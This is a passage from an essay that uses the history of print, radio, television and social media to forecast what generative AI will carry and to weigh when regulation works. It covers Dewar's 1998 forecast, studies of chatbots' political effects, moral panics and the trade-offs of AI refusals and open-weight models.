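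The evidence is weaker than five cases would suggest, because the cases are not independent. NBC and CBS ran networks in both radio and television, and crime stories passed from broadsides to newspapers to radio to television. The early web and social media cases both draw on evidence from Usenet. Survey statisticians adjust for overlap by replacing the number of cases, n, with n / (1 + (n − 1)r), where r is the correlation between cases. Nobody knows r for media. If it is 0.5, the five cases are equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones, and the rule gives 73%.

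The media on the list are also there because they succeeded. Citizens' band radio, which let American drivers talk to strangers in the 1970s, faded, and most of its content disappeared. Adding two such failures would make the record five out of seven and the forecast 6/9, or 67%. This correction matters less for generative AI than it would have in 2022, because ChatGPT now has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, according to *Is AI a moderating our information landscape?* (Kotran, 2026). The list also omits the telephone, which people use in private, as they do chatbots.

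Hindsight is a bigger problem. Incitement counts as radio's lasting trait only because we can look back and connect Germany in 1933 with Rwanda in 1994. Suppose each medium began with five disreputable types of content, and each type had an independent, even chance of lasting. The chance that at least one lasted would be 1 − 0.5⁵, or 97%, in a single medium, and 0.97⁵, or about 85%, in all five. We should therefore expect to find a lasting type in every medium even if chance alone decided which types lasted. Some disreputable type of AI content will almost certainly last, but the five cases give little help in predicting which one.

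### James Dewar's forecast of 1998

Forecasts written at the time avoid the problem of hindsight. One of the most careful is *The Information Age and the Printing Press* (Dewar, 1998), written for RAND, an American research institute. Dewar argued that printing was the first true one-to-many medium, that networked computers were the first many-to-many medium, and that their effects would be comparably deep. He called this "speculation of the highest order", but some of his claims can now be checked.

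| Dewar's claim | Result |
|---|---|
| By 2010, about 50% of US households will have computers, up from 28% | Too low: about three quarters had one |
| By 2010, 30% of households will be online, up from 11% | Much too low: about 70% were |
| E-mail, discussion groups and file transfer will still be popular in 2010 | Right |
| Copyright will not work on networked computers | Mostly wrong |
| The full effects will take decades to appear | Not yet possible to refute |
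| Unintended consequences will dominate | Too vague to score |

Dewar's household figures were too low, but he had described them as deliberately conservative, so the error is smaller than it looks. He based them on trends at the time, not on the analogy with the printing press. From that analogy, he argued that copyright had developed alongside the printed book and would not survive the book's replacement. Copying did become hard to police, but streaming services pay royalties on billions of plays, and the owners of cartoon characters soon got more control over what people made with Sora.

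He also argued from the comparison that governments should leave the internet alone, because the countries that had regulated the press least had gained most. His examples support this only in part. He attributes the limited effect of movable type in China to thousands of written characters and watery inks, which have nothing to do with regulation. China has also grown much richer since 1998 while heavily censoring its internet.

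China and Korea had movable type before Europe did, which complicates any forecast based on the printing press. If the same invention led to a Reformation in one place and to very little in another, forecasters cannot use it to predict what the next invention will do. The American press is a later example. In Columbia Journalism Review's *What 19th-Century Media Can Teach Us About the Future*, Alex Wright counts 37 newspapers in the former colonies at the end of the Revolutionary War and more than 20,000 by 1900. By then the country had about 5% of the world's people and over half its newspapers. Printers elsewhere could buy the same presses. Wright credits much of the difference to American law, especially the Post Office Act of 1792 and loose copyright rules that let papers reprint each other's stories.

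It is also too easy to choose a printing analogy that suits one's argument, because the press helped to spread Luther's theology, Copernicus's astronomy and Kramer's instructions for torturing witches. Dewar concentrated on the years from 1450 to 1650, which include the worst of the witch trials, but gave only a few lines to the harm that printing did. He acknowledged this gap and suggested studying how people had dealt with the harm.

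The most useful part of his paper for forecasting is a list of internet abuses that his colleague Jim Gillogly had compiled. Its nine entries are techniques for breaking into computers, chain letters, programs that post automatically, unsolicited advertising, publishing people's addresses so that strangers will harass them, deliberate provocation, pornography, viruses, and the interception of messages. Gillogly chose them because they were alarming at the time, and he could not have known which would last. At least seven are still common, while chain letters and intercepted messages are doubtful. Given seven out of nine, the rule of succession puts the probability that another abuse of the same kind will last at 8/11, or 73%. The nine come from one medium and no one has counted them consistently, but the list is better evidence of persistence than one drawn up afterwards.

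Predictions of how much damage an abuse will do have been less accurate. Kotran warned that deepfakes could distort public information and set off a series of crises. He now concedes he was partly wrong, and quotes a Harvard report that found that, as of late October 2026, no deepfake had stood out for seriously misleading a group of voters in the midterm elections.

### How generative AI differs

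A radio station sent the same programme to everybody, so Lundberg could count programmes in the schedules. A chatbot answers each person in private, and only the provider has the full record. The early content of AI is therefore harder to measure than television's was, although far more of it exists in writing. People also post much of their social media content to get reactions from others, whereas someone who asks a chatbot about a rash has no audience.

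The provider can also refuse each request before any content exists. The Federal Radio Commission could judge Brinkley only on what he had already broadcast, whereas OpenAI can block a sexual story at its first sentence and start allowing such stories the next day. The share of sexual content on ChatGPT therefore reflects OpenAI's rules as much as demand, and projecting it forward also requires forecasting the company's policy. Open-weight models have no such control, so their use is a better guide to what people would do if nobody stopped them.

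The third difference, that generative AI itself changed rapidly before and during its early period, weakens analogies with earlier media the most. Dewar notes that printing technology was largely in place after fifty years, while its effects took another century to become clear. An American television set did much the same job in 1961 as in 1949. Generative AI went from crude face-swaps in 2017 to fluent conversation in 2022 and convincing video in 2025.

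In 2022, ChatGPT users who wanted a program asked for a few lines of code and pasted them in by hand. AI agents now write, run and correct whole programs, and attackers use them to break into computer systems. Neither use had a counterpart among the chatbot conversations of 2022, so even a perfect count of those conversations would have given no baseline for forecasting them. Agents also have no predecessor in an older medium. Violent dramas were missing from television in January 1949, but crime stories were already popular in film and on radio.

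### Burn-Murdoch's forecast from structure

A forecaster can reason from how a medium works instead of from its early content. Burn-Murdoch did this in *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite* (Financial Times, March 2026). He argued that print and TikTok amplified radical voices by letting many more people publish, while radio and television were expensive to enter and so were left to elites and experts. He expected chatbots to resemble radio and television and to draw people towards moderate, expert opinion. *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?* (Roper, 2026) quotes the writer Dan Williams, who similarly argues that language models are "a technocratising force".

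Burn-Murdoch tested the idea using tens of thousands of Americans' answers to a political survey. He found that GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek moved conversations towards the centre-left and Grok towards the centre-right, and that all of them drew hardliners on both sides away from the extremes. This held even when the chatbot had information about the user's politics.

Language models, not people, played the users in these conversations, as James Rosen-Birch explains in UnHerd (2026). Burn-Murdoch calculated each user's new opinion by giving 80% of the weight to the old opinion and 20% to the chatbot's reply. On a scale from −10 (left) to 10 (right), a user at 10 who talks to a chatbot at 2 moves to 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2, or 8.4. Under this formula, anyone more extreme than the chatbot must become more moderate. With a weight of 5% for the reply, the same user would end at 9.6. Rosen-Birch objects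 that the research cited for the 20% tested chatbots instructed to persuade, which ordinary assistants are not. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by only one point.

The test therefore shows where chatbots' answers lie politically, but almost nothing about how far people follow them. A Swedish study supports the first finding. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) describes how researchers had six models write just over 148,000 texts on 107 issues before Sweden's election, then compared the texts with the parties' positions. Five models were usually near the middle, while Grok differed from the rest on migration, crime and gender. A central position does not always mean a moderate opinion, because a model can also end up there by refusing to take sides, as GPT mostly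 did.

Burn-Murdoch's history is weaker than his measurements. For its first fifty years, print served clergy, lawyers and schools, which would have put it in the elite group until the 1520s. Radio carried extremists, including Father Coughlin in the United States and RTLM in Rwanda. A reader of Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026) also objected to grouping American radio with television, because cheap local stations could serve minority tastes. In Germany, radio first hindered the Nazis and then helped them, though its structure hadn't changed. High entry costs leave a medium under the control of a few people, who may themselves be extremists.

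After ChatGPT's release, comments on Reddit's largest political forum became more polarized but also more polite. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues, 2026) compared millions of comments from before and after the release, scoring each comment's politics by how closely its wording matched that of Democrats or Republicans in Congress. Left-leaning commenters moved further left and right-leaning commenters further right, by enough to put a typical commenter in the most extreme 30% of their own side. The typical comment also became less toxic than about four-fifths of earlier comments.

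Wang and colleagues attribute the first change to comments that seemed to involve AI, which tended to agree with the post they answered. This reinforced the group's view in replies to people on the same side and softened disagreement in replies to opponents, but the reinforcing effect was much stronger. ChatGPT is a plausible cause because the shift was concentrated among occasional commenters, whose writing showed the clearest signs of AI. But ChatGPT became available to everyone on the same day, so the study could not use a forum without it for comparison, and its method of detecting AI writing is probabilistic. The study's results and Burn-Murdoch's could both be right, since the study looks at what people post with AI's help and Burn-Murdoch looks at what they read in private.

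Design can also change the outcome. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), people talked to chatbots that played a supporter of one party or the other. Talking to a chatbot that played an opponent but unexpectedly agreed with them reduced hostility between the parties by about five points. A chatbot that played someone from their own side but disagreed with them also reduced hostility, though users may like those conversations less.

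A company that depends on pleasing users has little reason to give them accurate answers. Kotran is more hopeful because AI companies' most important customers are businesses, which need accurate answers, whereas Brady and Finkel look at the free version and its advertisements. Today's chatbots probably pull their users slightly towards the centre, but Grok shows that an owner can choose otherwise, and a company can retrain a model far faster than a television network can replace its staff.

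### Four forecasts for 2030

The evidence supports forecasts about particular uses better than forecasts about the medium as a whole. Anyone will be able to check these four forecasts by the end of 2030. Their probabilities are judgements informed by the cases, not calculations.

| Forecast | Latest figure | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The Internet Watch Foundation will confirm more than 1,000 reports containing realistic AI-made child abuse material in 2029 | 491 in 2025 | 80% |
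| Relationships, personal reflection, games and role-play together will be under 5% of ChatGPT messages in the last comparable figures OpenAI publishes before 2030 | 2.3% in mid-2025 | 75% |
| In 2029, AI will make more than half of the new songs on Deezer but get under 5% of genuine plays | 34% of new songs, under 0.5% of plays | 65% |
| If researchers repeat the Swedish test in 2029 with the six most-used models, at least four will again land near the middle | Five of six in 2026 | 70% |

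The forecast about abuse material follows the pattern of pornography on the web and seven of Gillogly's nine abuses, which grew in volume regardless of whether their share of the total rose or fell. The forecast could fail if the material becomes so realistic that analysts can no longer recognise it as AI-made.

Companionship and role-play should stay a small part of ChatGPT use because other uses keep growing, as they did on the web. The main risk to this forecast is that OpenAI revives its plan for erotica or comes to depend on advertising. A share well above 5% would support Brady and Finkel's view that income determines content.

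The music forecast tests whether the gap between how much AI music is made and how much people listen to it can stay as wide as it is now. It has the lowest probability of the four forecasts because AI is improving quickly and a few popular artists could close the gap. The Swedish forecast tests whether Burn-Murdoch's argument holds or the owners of other chatbots follow Grok's example.

None of the four forecasts is about AI agents, for which the older media offer no comparable case. If the probabilities are about right, three of the forecasts should come true. If the forecasts are also independent, the chance that all four come true is about 27%.

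## When intervention changed what a medium carried

Any of these forecasts could fail if a government or company changes the rules. In the older media, some interventions changed what audiences saw within weeks, while others drove the content elsewhere or did almost nothing. People often blame the failures on bad timing.

### The Collingridge dilemma

The British researcher David Collingridge described the problem of timing in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it cheaply, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, businesses, habits and other technologies have grown up around it, and changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge wrote that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen", a line Evgeny Morozov chose for Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012).

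Collingridge thought control was still possible. He advised governments to keep several options open, to keep monitoring their decisions, and to prefer those whose mistakes are quick to find and cheap to correct. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, point out that other scholars cite his dilemma far more often than they engage with the rest of his work. They also criticise him for not explaining who counts as affected by a technology or how to give those people a say. This gap matters for deepfakes because the women in the pictures are usually not the people using the tools.

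*Social Control of Technological Risks* tests the dilemma against about forty years of environmental and safety regulation and finds it real but often manageable. Late regulation can work even on an old industry. Estimated American deaths from coal-fired power fell from 23,600 in 2004 to 13,200 in 2010, which the article attributes to tighter controls. Early regulation is easier when a new technology does harm in a familiar way, because regulators already know what to look for. It is harder when the harm depends on how people respond to the technology, or when the technology is too loosely defined for one rule to fit. The article puts artificial intelligence in this last group.

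Generative AI as a whole fits that description, but some of its uses don't. Anyone could have predicted that a fake nude would harm the woman in it. Facebook's effect on students was much harder to foresee, because it depended on how they compared themselves with their friends.

### Early and late action in the cases

| Intervention | Age of the medium | Result | Cost or side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
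| Refusal of KFKB's licence, 1930 | 10 years | Brinkley moved to Mexico and was back on the air in 1931 | Ending his broadcasts took ten more years and a second government |
| Quiz-show law, 1960 | 13 years | Rigging apparently stopped | Very little |
| Communications Decency Act, 1996 | 3 years | The Supreme Court struck down its indecency rules | It would have removed lawful material for adults |
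| V-chip, 1996 | 49 years | 16% of parents said they had used it | A chip in nearly every new set |
| Reddit's closure of its deepfake forum, 2018 | 3 months, counting from the forum's opening | Specialist websites replaced it | Very little |
| Australia's under-16 rule, 2025 | 22 years | Children with accounts fell from 52% to 42% | Age checks, which sometimes got ages wrong |
| Limits on Grok's images on X, 2026 | 4 years | Public images dropped sharply, with private ones uncounted | Free users lost the feature |

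How well an intervention worked had no clear relation to how early it came. Reddit acted within about three months, but the number of deepfakes kept growing. Congress acted on quiz shows near the end of television's early period and got the best result in the table. Seven cases are too few to rule out an effect of timing, but they show that acting early is not enough.

In other cases, people did fail to act early because they didn't know about the harm. Facebook began harming students' mental health in 2004, but the study that measured this appeared in 2022. Nobody could have used test scores to justify restricting Mediaset's cartoons in 1982, because researchers did not analyse those scores until decades later.

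The Australian rule shows how a technology becomes harder to control as it spreads. Teenagers there were reluctant to give up social media unless most of their peers did. In 2005, when few people of any age had social media accounts, a teenager who stayed off would have missed much less.

Late action can also require more intrusive methods. *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (Orben, 2020) used Britain's plan to check the ages of visitors to pornographic sites as an example of Collingridge's problem, warning that it would require databases of extremely sensitive information and limit the whole population's freedom. Britain brought in strict checks anyway in July 2025, when the web was 32 years old, and they burdened adults who were doing nothing illegal.

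The most common reason interventions failed was that people could take the content elsewhere, as Brinkley, Reddit's deepfake users and AI Dungeon's players did. Quiz producers couldn't, because a national quiz show needed a network and there were only three.

A hypothetical calculation shows how much evasion matters. Suppose that some type of content would do 5 units of damage a year, that proof of the harm will take 10 years, and that a rule would impose a burden of 10 units over that time. If the harm is 90% likely to be real and nobody can evade the rule, acting now prevents an expected 0.9 × 5 × 10, or 45 units of damage. If four fifths of the content moves elsewhere, the rule prevents only 9 units, which is less than its burden. A rule that nobody can evade would still be worth having if the harm were only 30% likely, because it would prevent an expected 15 units. The case for early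 action can therefore be stronger for a doubtful harm than for a near-certain one, if the rule against the doubtful harm is much harder to evade.

### Five instruments compared

| Instrument | Success | Failure | Condition that mattered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior censorship | English political pamphlets before 1641 | Aretino's dialogues, the *Malleus* | Few printers, and censors who objected to the content |
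| Licensing | Brinkley's Kansas station | Brinkley's Mexican station | Scarce frequencies and authority over the transmitter |
| Liability | Rigged quizzes | Communications Decency Act | A narrow offence and a small number of firms |
| Industry codes | Crime and horror comics after 1954 | Television violence after 1952 | Whether breaking the code cost a firm its outlet |
| Design and ranking | Angry posts in the Twitter experiment | V-chip | Whether the change applied without users doing anything |

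Governments censored books before publication because punishment afterwards came too late. Dickinson (2026) explains in *Law Proofing the Future* that by the time officials had found a seditious pamphlet and its printer, many copies might already be in circulation. The English Crown therefore licensed books and limited the number of printers. These controls restrained political argument far more than they restrained murder ballads.

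Licensing gave American officials power over radio. Two stations on the same frequency drown each other out, so someone had to choose between them, and officials could enforce the choice because a transmitter is easy to find. Such control can also pass to a government that abuses it, as it did in Germany when the Nazis took power in 1933.

Liability worked against quiz-show fraud because Congress defined the offence narrowly and the culprits were identifiable companies in New York. The word "indecent" in the Communications Decency Act, by contrast, covered far more than Congress could lawfully ban. Badly designed liability can increase the content it is meant to reduce, as the Prodigy ruling threatened to do before Congress passed Section 230.

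Comics and television make the best comparison because both industries adopted codes in the early 1950s to keep the government from regulating them. The psychiatrist Fredric Wertham blamed comics for juvenile delinquency in *Seduction of the Innocent* (1954), and a Senate subcommittee held hearings that year. In October the publishers adopted the Comics Code, which banned nudity and explicit violence and required respect for established authority. According to Dickinson, the industry then turned mainly to simple children's comics such as *Archie*, and the code shaped American comics for decades.

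The television code also forbade detailed brutality, but violent genres flourished under it, probably because the penalty for breaking it was weaker. A station that lost its seal could keep broadcasting, while a comics publisher that broke the comics code could lose access to newsstands, because wholesalers often refused to distribute comics without that code's seal.

Of the voluntary rules in these cases, the Comics Code changed its medium's content the most, but there is no good evidence that it reduced delinquency. Orben notes that adolescent aggression remained a serious problem and that people later blamed it on video games and music lyrics instead. An intervention can fully achieve its intended change in content without reducing the harm.

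Changes to design or ranking avoid one weakness of the other instruments because they reach people on the service they already use. When Twitter's posts were ranked by what users said they wanted, people saw less anger without switching services or choosing a setting. By contrast, parents had to set up the V-chip themselves, and most never did. Ranking is also easy to correct, as Collingridge advised, but this means a company can easily reverse improvements too.

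### Moral panics

*Folk Devils and Moral Panics* (Cohen, 1972) popularized the idea of a moral panic with a study of how Britain reacted to two youth groups, the Mods and Rockers. In Cohen's account, a group or event comes to look like a threat to society's values, and the press stereotypes it. Editors, bishops and politicians condemn it, and experts offer diagnoses. The alarm then fades, though it may lead to new laws.

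Garland (2008), in *On the concept of moral panic*, lists five features of a moral panic from the standard textbook: concern, hostility towards the people blamed, broad agreement, disproportion, and a sudden rise that can end as suddenly. He adds moral soul-searching and the belief that the problem is a symptom of something deeper.

Cohen describes a British example from 1993, when two ten-year-old boys murdered the toddler James Bulger. The trial judge suspected that violent videos might be part of the explanation. Newspapers soon linked the crime to the horror film *Child's Play 3*, and Scotland's largest video chain burnt its copies. Four months later a senior police officer said that checks on the families' homes and rental records had found no sign that anyone there had watched the film or anything like it.

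Calling something a moral panic means that people have exaggerated the extent of a problem, or its importance compared with more serious problems. Cohen stresses that it does not mean the problem is imaginary. Garland writes that the underlying problem may turn out to be serious, trivial or invented. He puts the early modern witch hunts in the last group, because the threat was a delusion, though the victims were real. The witch hunts were the deadliest moral panic in the history of print, and printed books may have helped to spread them, but they were not a panic about print itself. *Social media and moral panics* argues that social media intensify panics as well as being a subject of them.

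### Orben's cycle of research

Orben attributes research's frequent failure to settle these alarms to what she calls a Sisyphean cycle, after the king in Greek myth who had to keep rolling the same boulder uphill. The public starts to worry about a new technology, and politicians take up the issue but leave scientists to find the answers. The scientists start almost from nothing because they have no shared theory that carries over from the previous technology. Before they finish, attention shifts to a newer technology and the cycle begins again.

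In 1941 the paediatrician Mary Preston reported that more than half of the children she had studied were severely addicted to crime stories on radio and in films, and compared some to alcoholics. Researchers later asked whether children were addicted to comics, television, video games and social media too. Orben observes that with each new technology, researchers typically begin by asking whether the whole technology harms all children, and only later ask which children are harmed and by which uses.

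The best studies of older media also came far too late to guide policy. Hennigan and colleagues published their work on television and crime 27 years after the second group of cities got television. In 2008, Gentzkow and Shapiro analysed test scores from 1965.

These delays were avoidable, because the police figures and test scores had existed for decades. AI companies release many products and features in some countries before others. If they published the release dates and the number of users in each place, researchers could within a year or two compare early and late places as those studies did.

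In *Fixing the science of digital technology harms*, Orben and Matias (2025) call for policy and research to proceed together. Their proposals, as summarised by the University of Cambridge, include public registries where people can report harms. Expert or citizen panels would decide how much evidence is enough to start testing a remedy, and less would be needed if a company obstructed research. A registry would help identify victims, but it would measure trends poorly, because reports also rise when a problem gets publicity.

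Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025) argue in *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* that small or null effects in randomised trials are often wrongly taken to show that concern about social media is overstated. A trial in which a few hundred people leave a platform cannot show what would happen if all their friends left as well.

### Telling a justified alarm from a panic

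Dickinson argues that people marvel at a new technology, then fear it, and finally pass laws that do more harm than the technology would have done. His historical examples include the Church's Index, fears about the novel, the Comics Code and a newspaper's warning in 1899 that magazines would spread "brain-rot". These cases support his argument, but a list of overreactions cannot show how often alarm is mistaken. The alarm about Brinkley and about rigged quizzes, for example, was justified.

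When the alarm was raised, two questions would have separated most of the past cases. Could anyone identify the people harmed and explain how they were harmed? Did the evidence include a fair comparison or some direct proof?

| Alarm | Identifiable victims | Evidence available at the time | Later judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brinkley's prescriptions, 1930 | Patients he had never met | His own broadcasts and business records | Justified |
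| *The War of the Worlds*, 1938 | Some frightened listeners | News reports, then a poll taken six weeks later | Mostly panic |
| Comics, 1954 | Troubled children, with no proof that comics were the cause | No comparison with other children | Mostly panic |
| Rigged quizzes, 1958–59 | Honest contestants and viewers | A notebook and registered letters containing answers | Justified |
| "Cyberporn", 1995 | Few | A percentage of the wrong total | Panic about the amount |
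| Predators on MySpace, 2006 | Some children | Surveys showing fewer unwanted approaches | Exaggerated |
| Sexual deepfakes, 2019 | The women shown | Public videos and an incomplete count | Justified |

A psychiatrist told the Senate subcommittee that comics had influenced "every single delinquent or disturbed child" in one study. That would be evidence that comics were harmful only if well-behaved children rarely read them, but most children read comics at the time.

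*What I didn't grow up with is dangerous* found that people with personal experience of a technology are less likely to believe that it corrupts the young. Alarm that comes mainly from people who have never used a technology therefore deserves more suspicion than alarm from its users or victims. Financial interest is another reason for suspicion, because it can lead people to exaggerate a danger or play it down. Newspapers profited from making radio look dangerous, and AI companies profit when people dismiss criticism of them as panic.

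An obvious weakness of these tests is that it is easy to devise questions that fit seven known outcomes. They also work only when somebody has given a warning. Nobody warned in the 1980s that Mediaset's light entertainment would change how Italians voted, so there was no claim to test.

### Which AI harms justify acting now

Sexual deepfakes and AI-made images of child abuse pass both tests. The harm is also familiar, though the technology is new. *When AI ethicists shoot from the hip* argues that blackmail with deepfakes is an old wrong that raises no new ethical puzzle. Dickinson concludes from similar reasoning that general law against fraud and injury can usually deal with new technology. But familiarity is also a good argument for acting early, because lawmakers who already understand a harm don't need to wait for decades of research.

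General law can have gaps too, as prosecutors found in the quiz scandals. The Take It Down Act closed a similar gap in federal criminal law on fake intimate images. Its ban depends on consent, which is much easier to define than indecency.

In some cases, the victim is known but the science is unsettled. Orben and Matias begin with Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from London who died by suicide in 2017. A coroner found that depression and the negative effects of online content had caused her death, yet researchers still disagree about how such content affects young people in general. The coroner could be right even if the average effect is close to zero, because a product can be dangerous to only a few people. Teenagers' use of AI companions raises the same difficulty. Restrictions aimed at the few people at risk suit such cases better than a general ban or a long wait, and a company can adjust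 them as evidence arrives.

The case for waiting is strongest for slop. The 1899 warning about magazines predicted that millions of people would think "like birds, in little broken thoughts", and critics now say something similar about AI videos. Wertham thought society should protect children as a good gardener protects plants, by spraying the whole field. Such broad restrictions also suppress work that nobody meant to harm, and nobody can count the good comics that artists never drew. People have disagreed about quality in every medium, and audiences already ignore most AI-made music.

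Waiting makes less sense for slop that deceives people or overwhelms a service. arXiv's limit on submissions is a reasonable response to overload, because it does not depend on anyone's taste and arXiv can lift it at any time.

Early rules can also help the companies they are supposed to restrain. Dickinson argues that large firms have the money and organisation to shape regulation, and can afford compliance costs that smaller rivals cannot. When Mississippi required social media platforms to check users' ages, the small network Bluesky stopped operating there, and Mastodon said it did not have the means to comply. This is good evidence about one expensive requirement, but it doesn't show that all early rules have the same effect. The quiz-show law, for example, cost honest producers nothing. Exempting small companies would reduce the problem, but the content could then move to their platforms.

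### Lessons from regulating social media

Abiri (2025), in *Generative AI as Digital Media*, worries more about regulating too late. He treats chatbots as the next stage of the algorithmic media that began with search engines and social networks, and thinks that calling AI a complete revolution risks repeating the decades in which those media went largely unregulated. In his view, laws such as the EU's AI Act focus on measurable risks and neglect whether people can trust the companies that now shape public debate. He prefers the approach of the EU's Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms, and also discusses changing liability shields such as Section 230, increasing competition, and legally requiring companies to act in their users' interests.

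The comparison fits chatbots when people use them for news and opinion, but not when they use them to write code. Abiri also predicts that personalised AI will create narrower echo chambers than social media did. So far, the Swedish test of chatbots is evidence against this. A duty to act in users' interests would be useful either way, because it would also cover flattery and bad medical advice.

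*Generative AI Regulation Can Learn From Social Media Regulation* (Appel, 2024) makes more modest proposals, including audits, access for outside researchers, and larger safety teams. Appel has worked on research projects with Meta, but acknowledges that social media companies' self-regulation did not always work. Access for researchers should come first, because it restricts nobody's speech and because without it nobody outside the companies can tell whether the other measures are working.

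### Refusals and open-weight models

Appel notes that social media companies mostly remove posts after users have published them, whereas AI companies can refuse a request before anything is produced. A refusal by ChatGPT resembles a broadcast regulator's decision because both depend on scarcity. Radio stations needed one of a limited number of frequencies, and people who want the most capable AI have to rely on one of a few companies because training such a system is extremely expensive.

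Refusals also resemble the older system of press censorship because they block material before it appears. KFKB got a hearing and an appeal in court, but users have no comparable right when an AI company refuses them. Appel points out that a model can leave something out of an answer without explaining why, so the user may not even notice. A government that told companies what to refuse would gain much of the power that English licensers had, with far less public scrutiny.

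Open-weight models limit this power because users can remove the restrictions that a company built in, much as the Mexican border limited American radio regulation. Mexico could eventually close Brinkley's station because it stood in one place, but nobody can recall a model file that thousands of people have copied.

Refusals can still prevent a lot of harm, because most people don't go to much trouble to get around them. Nudify sites and open-weight models were already available in December 2025, but when Grok became an easy way to undress people on X, the number of images it posted rose about fourteenfold in nine days. Many of the people making those requests had probably never looked for a specialist tool. A block at a large provider is therefore likely to stop mostly casual users and few determined offenders.
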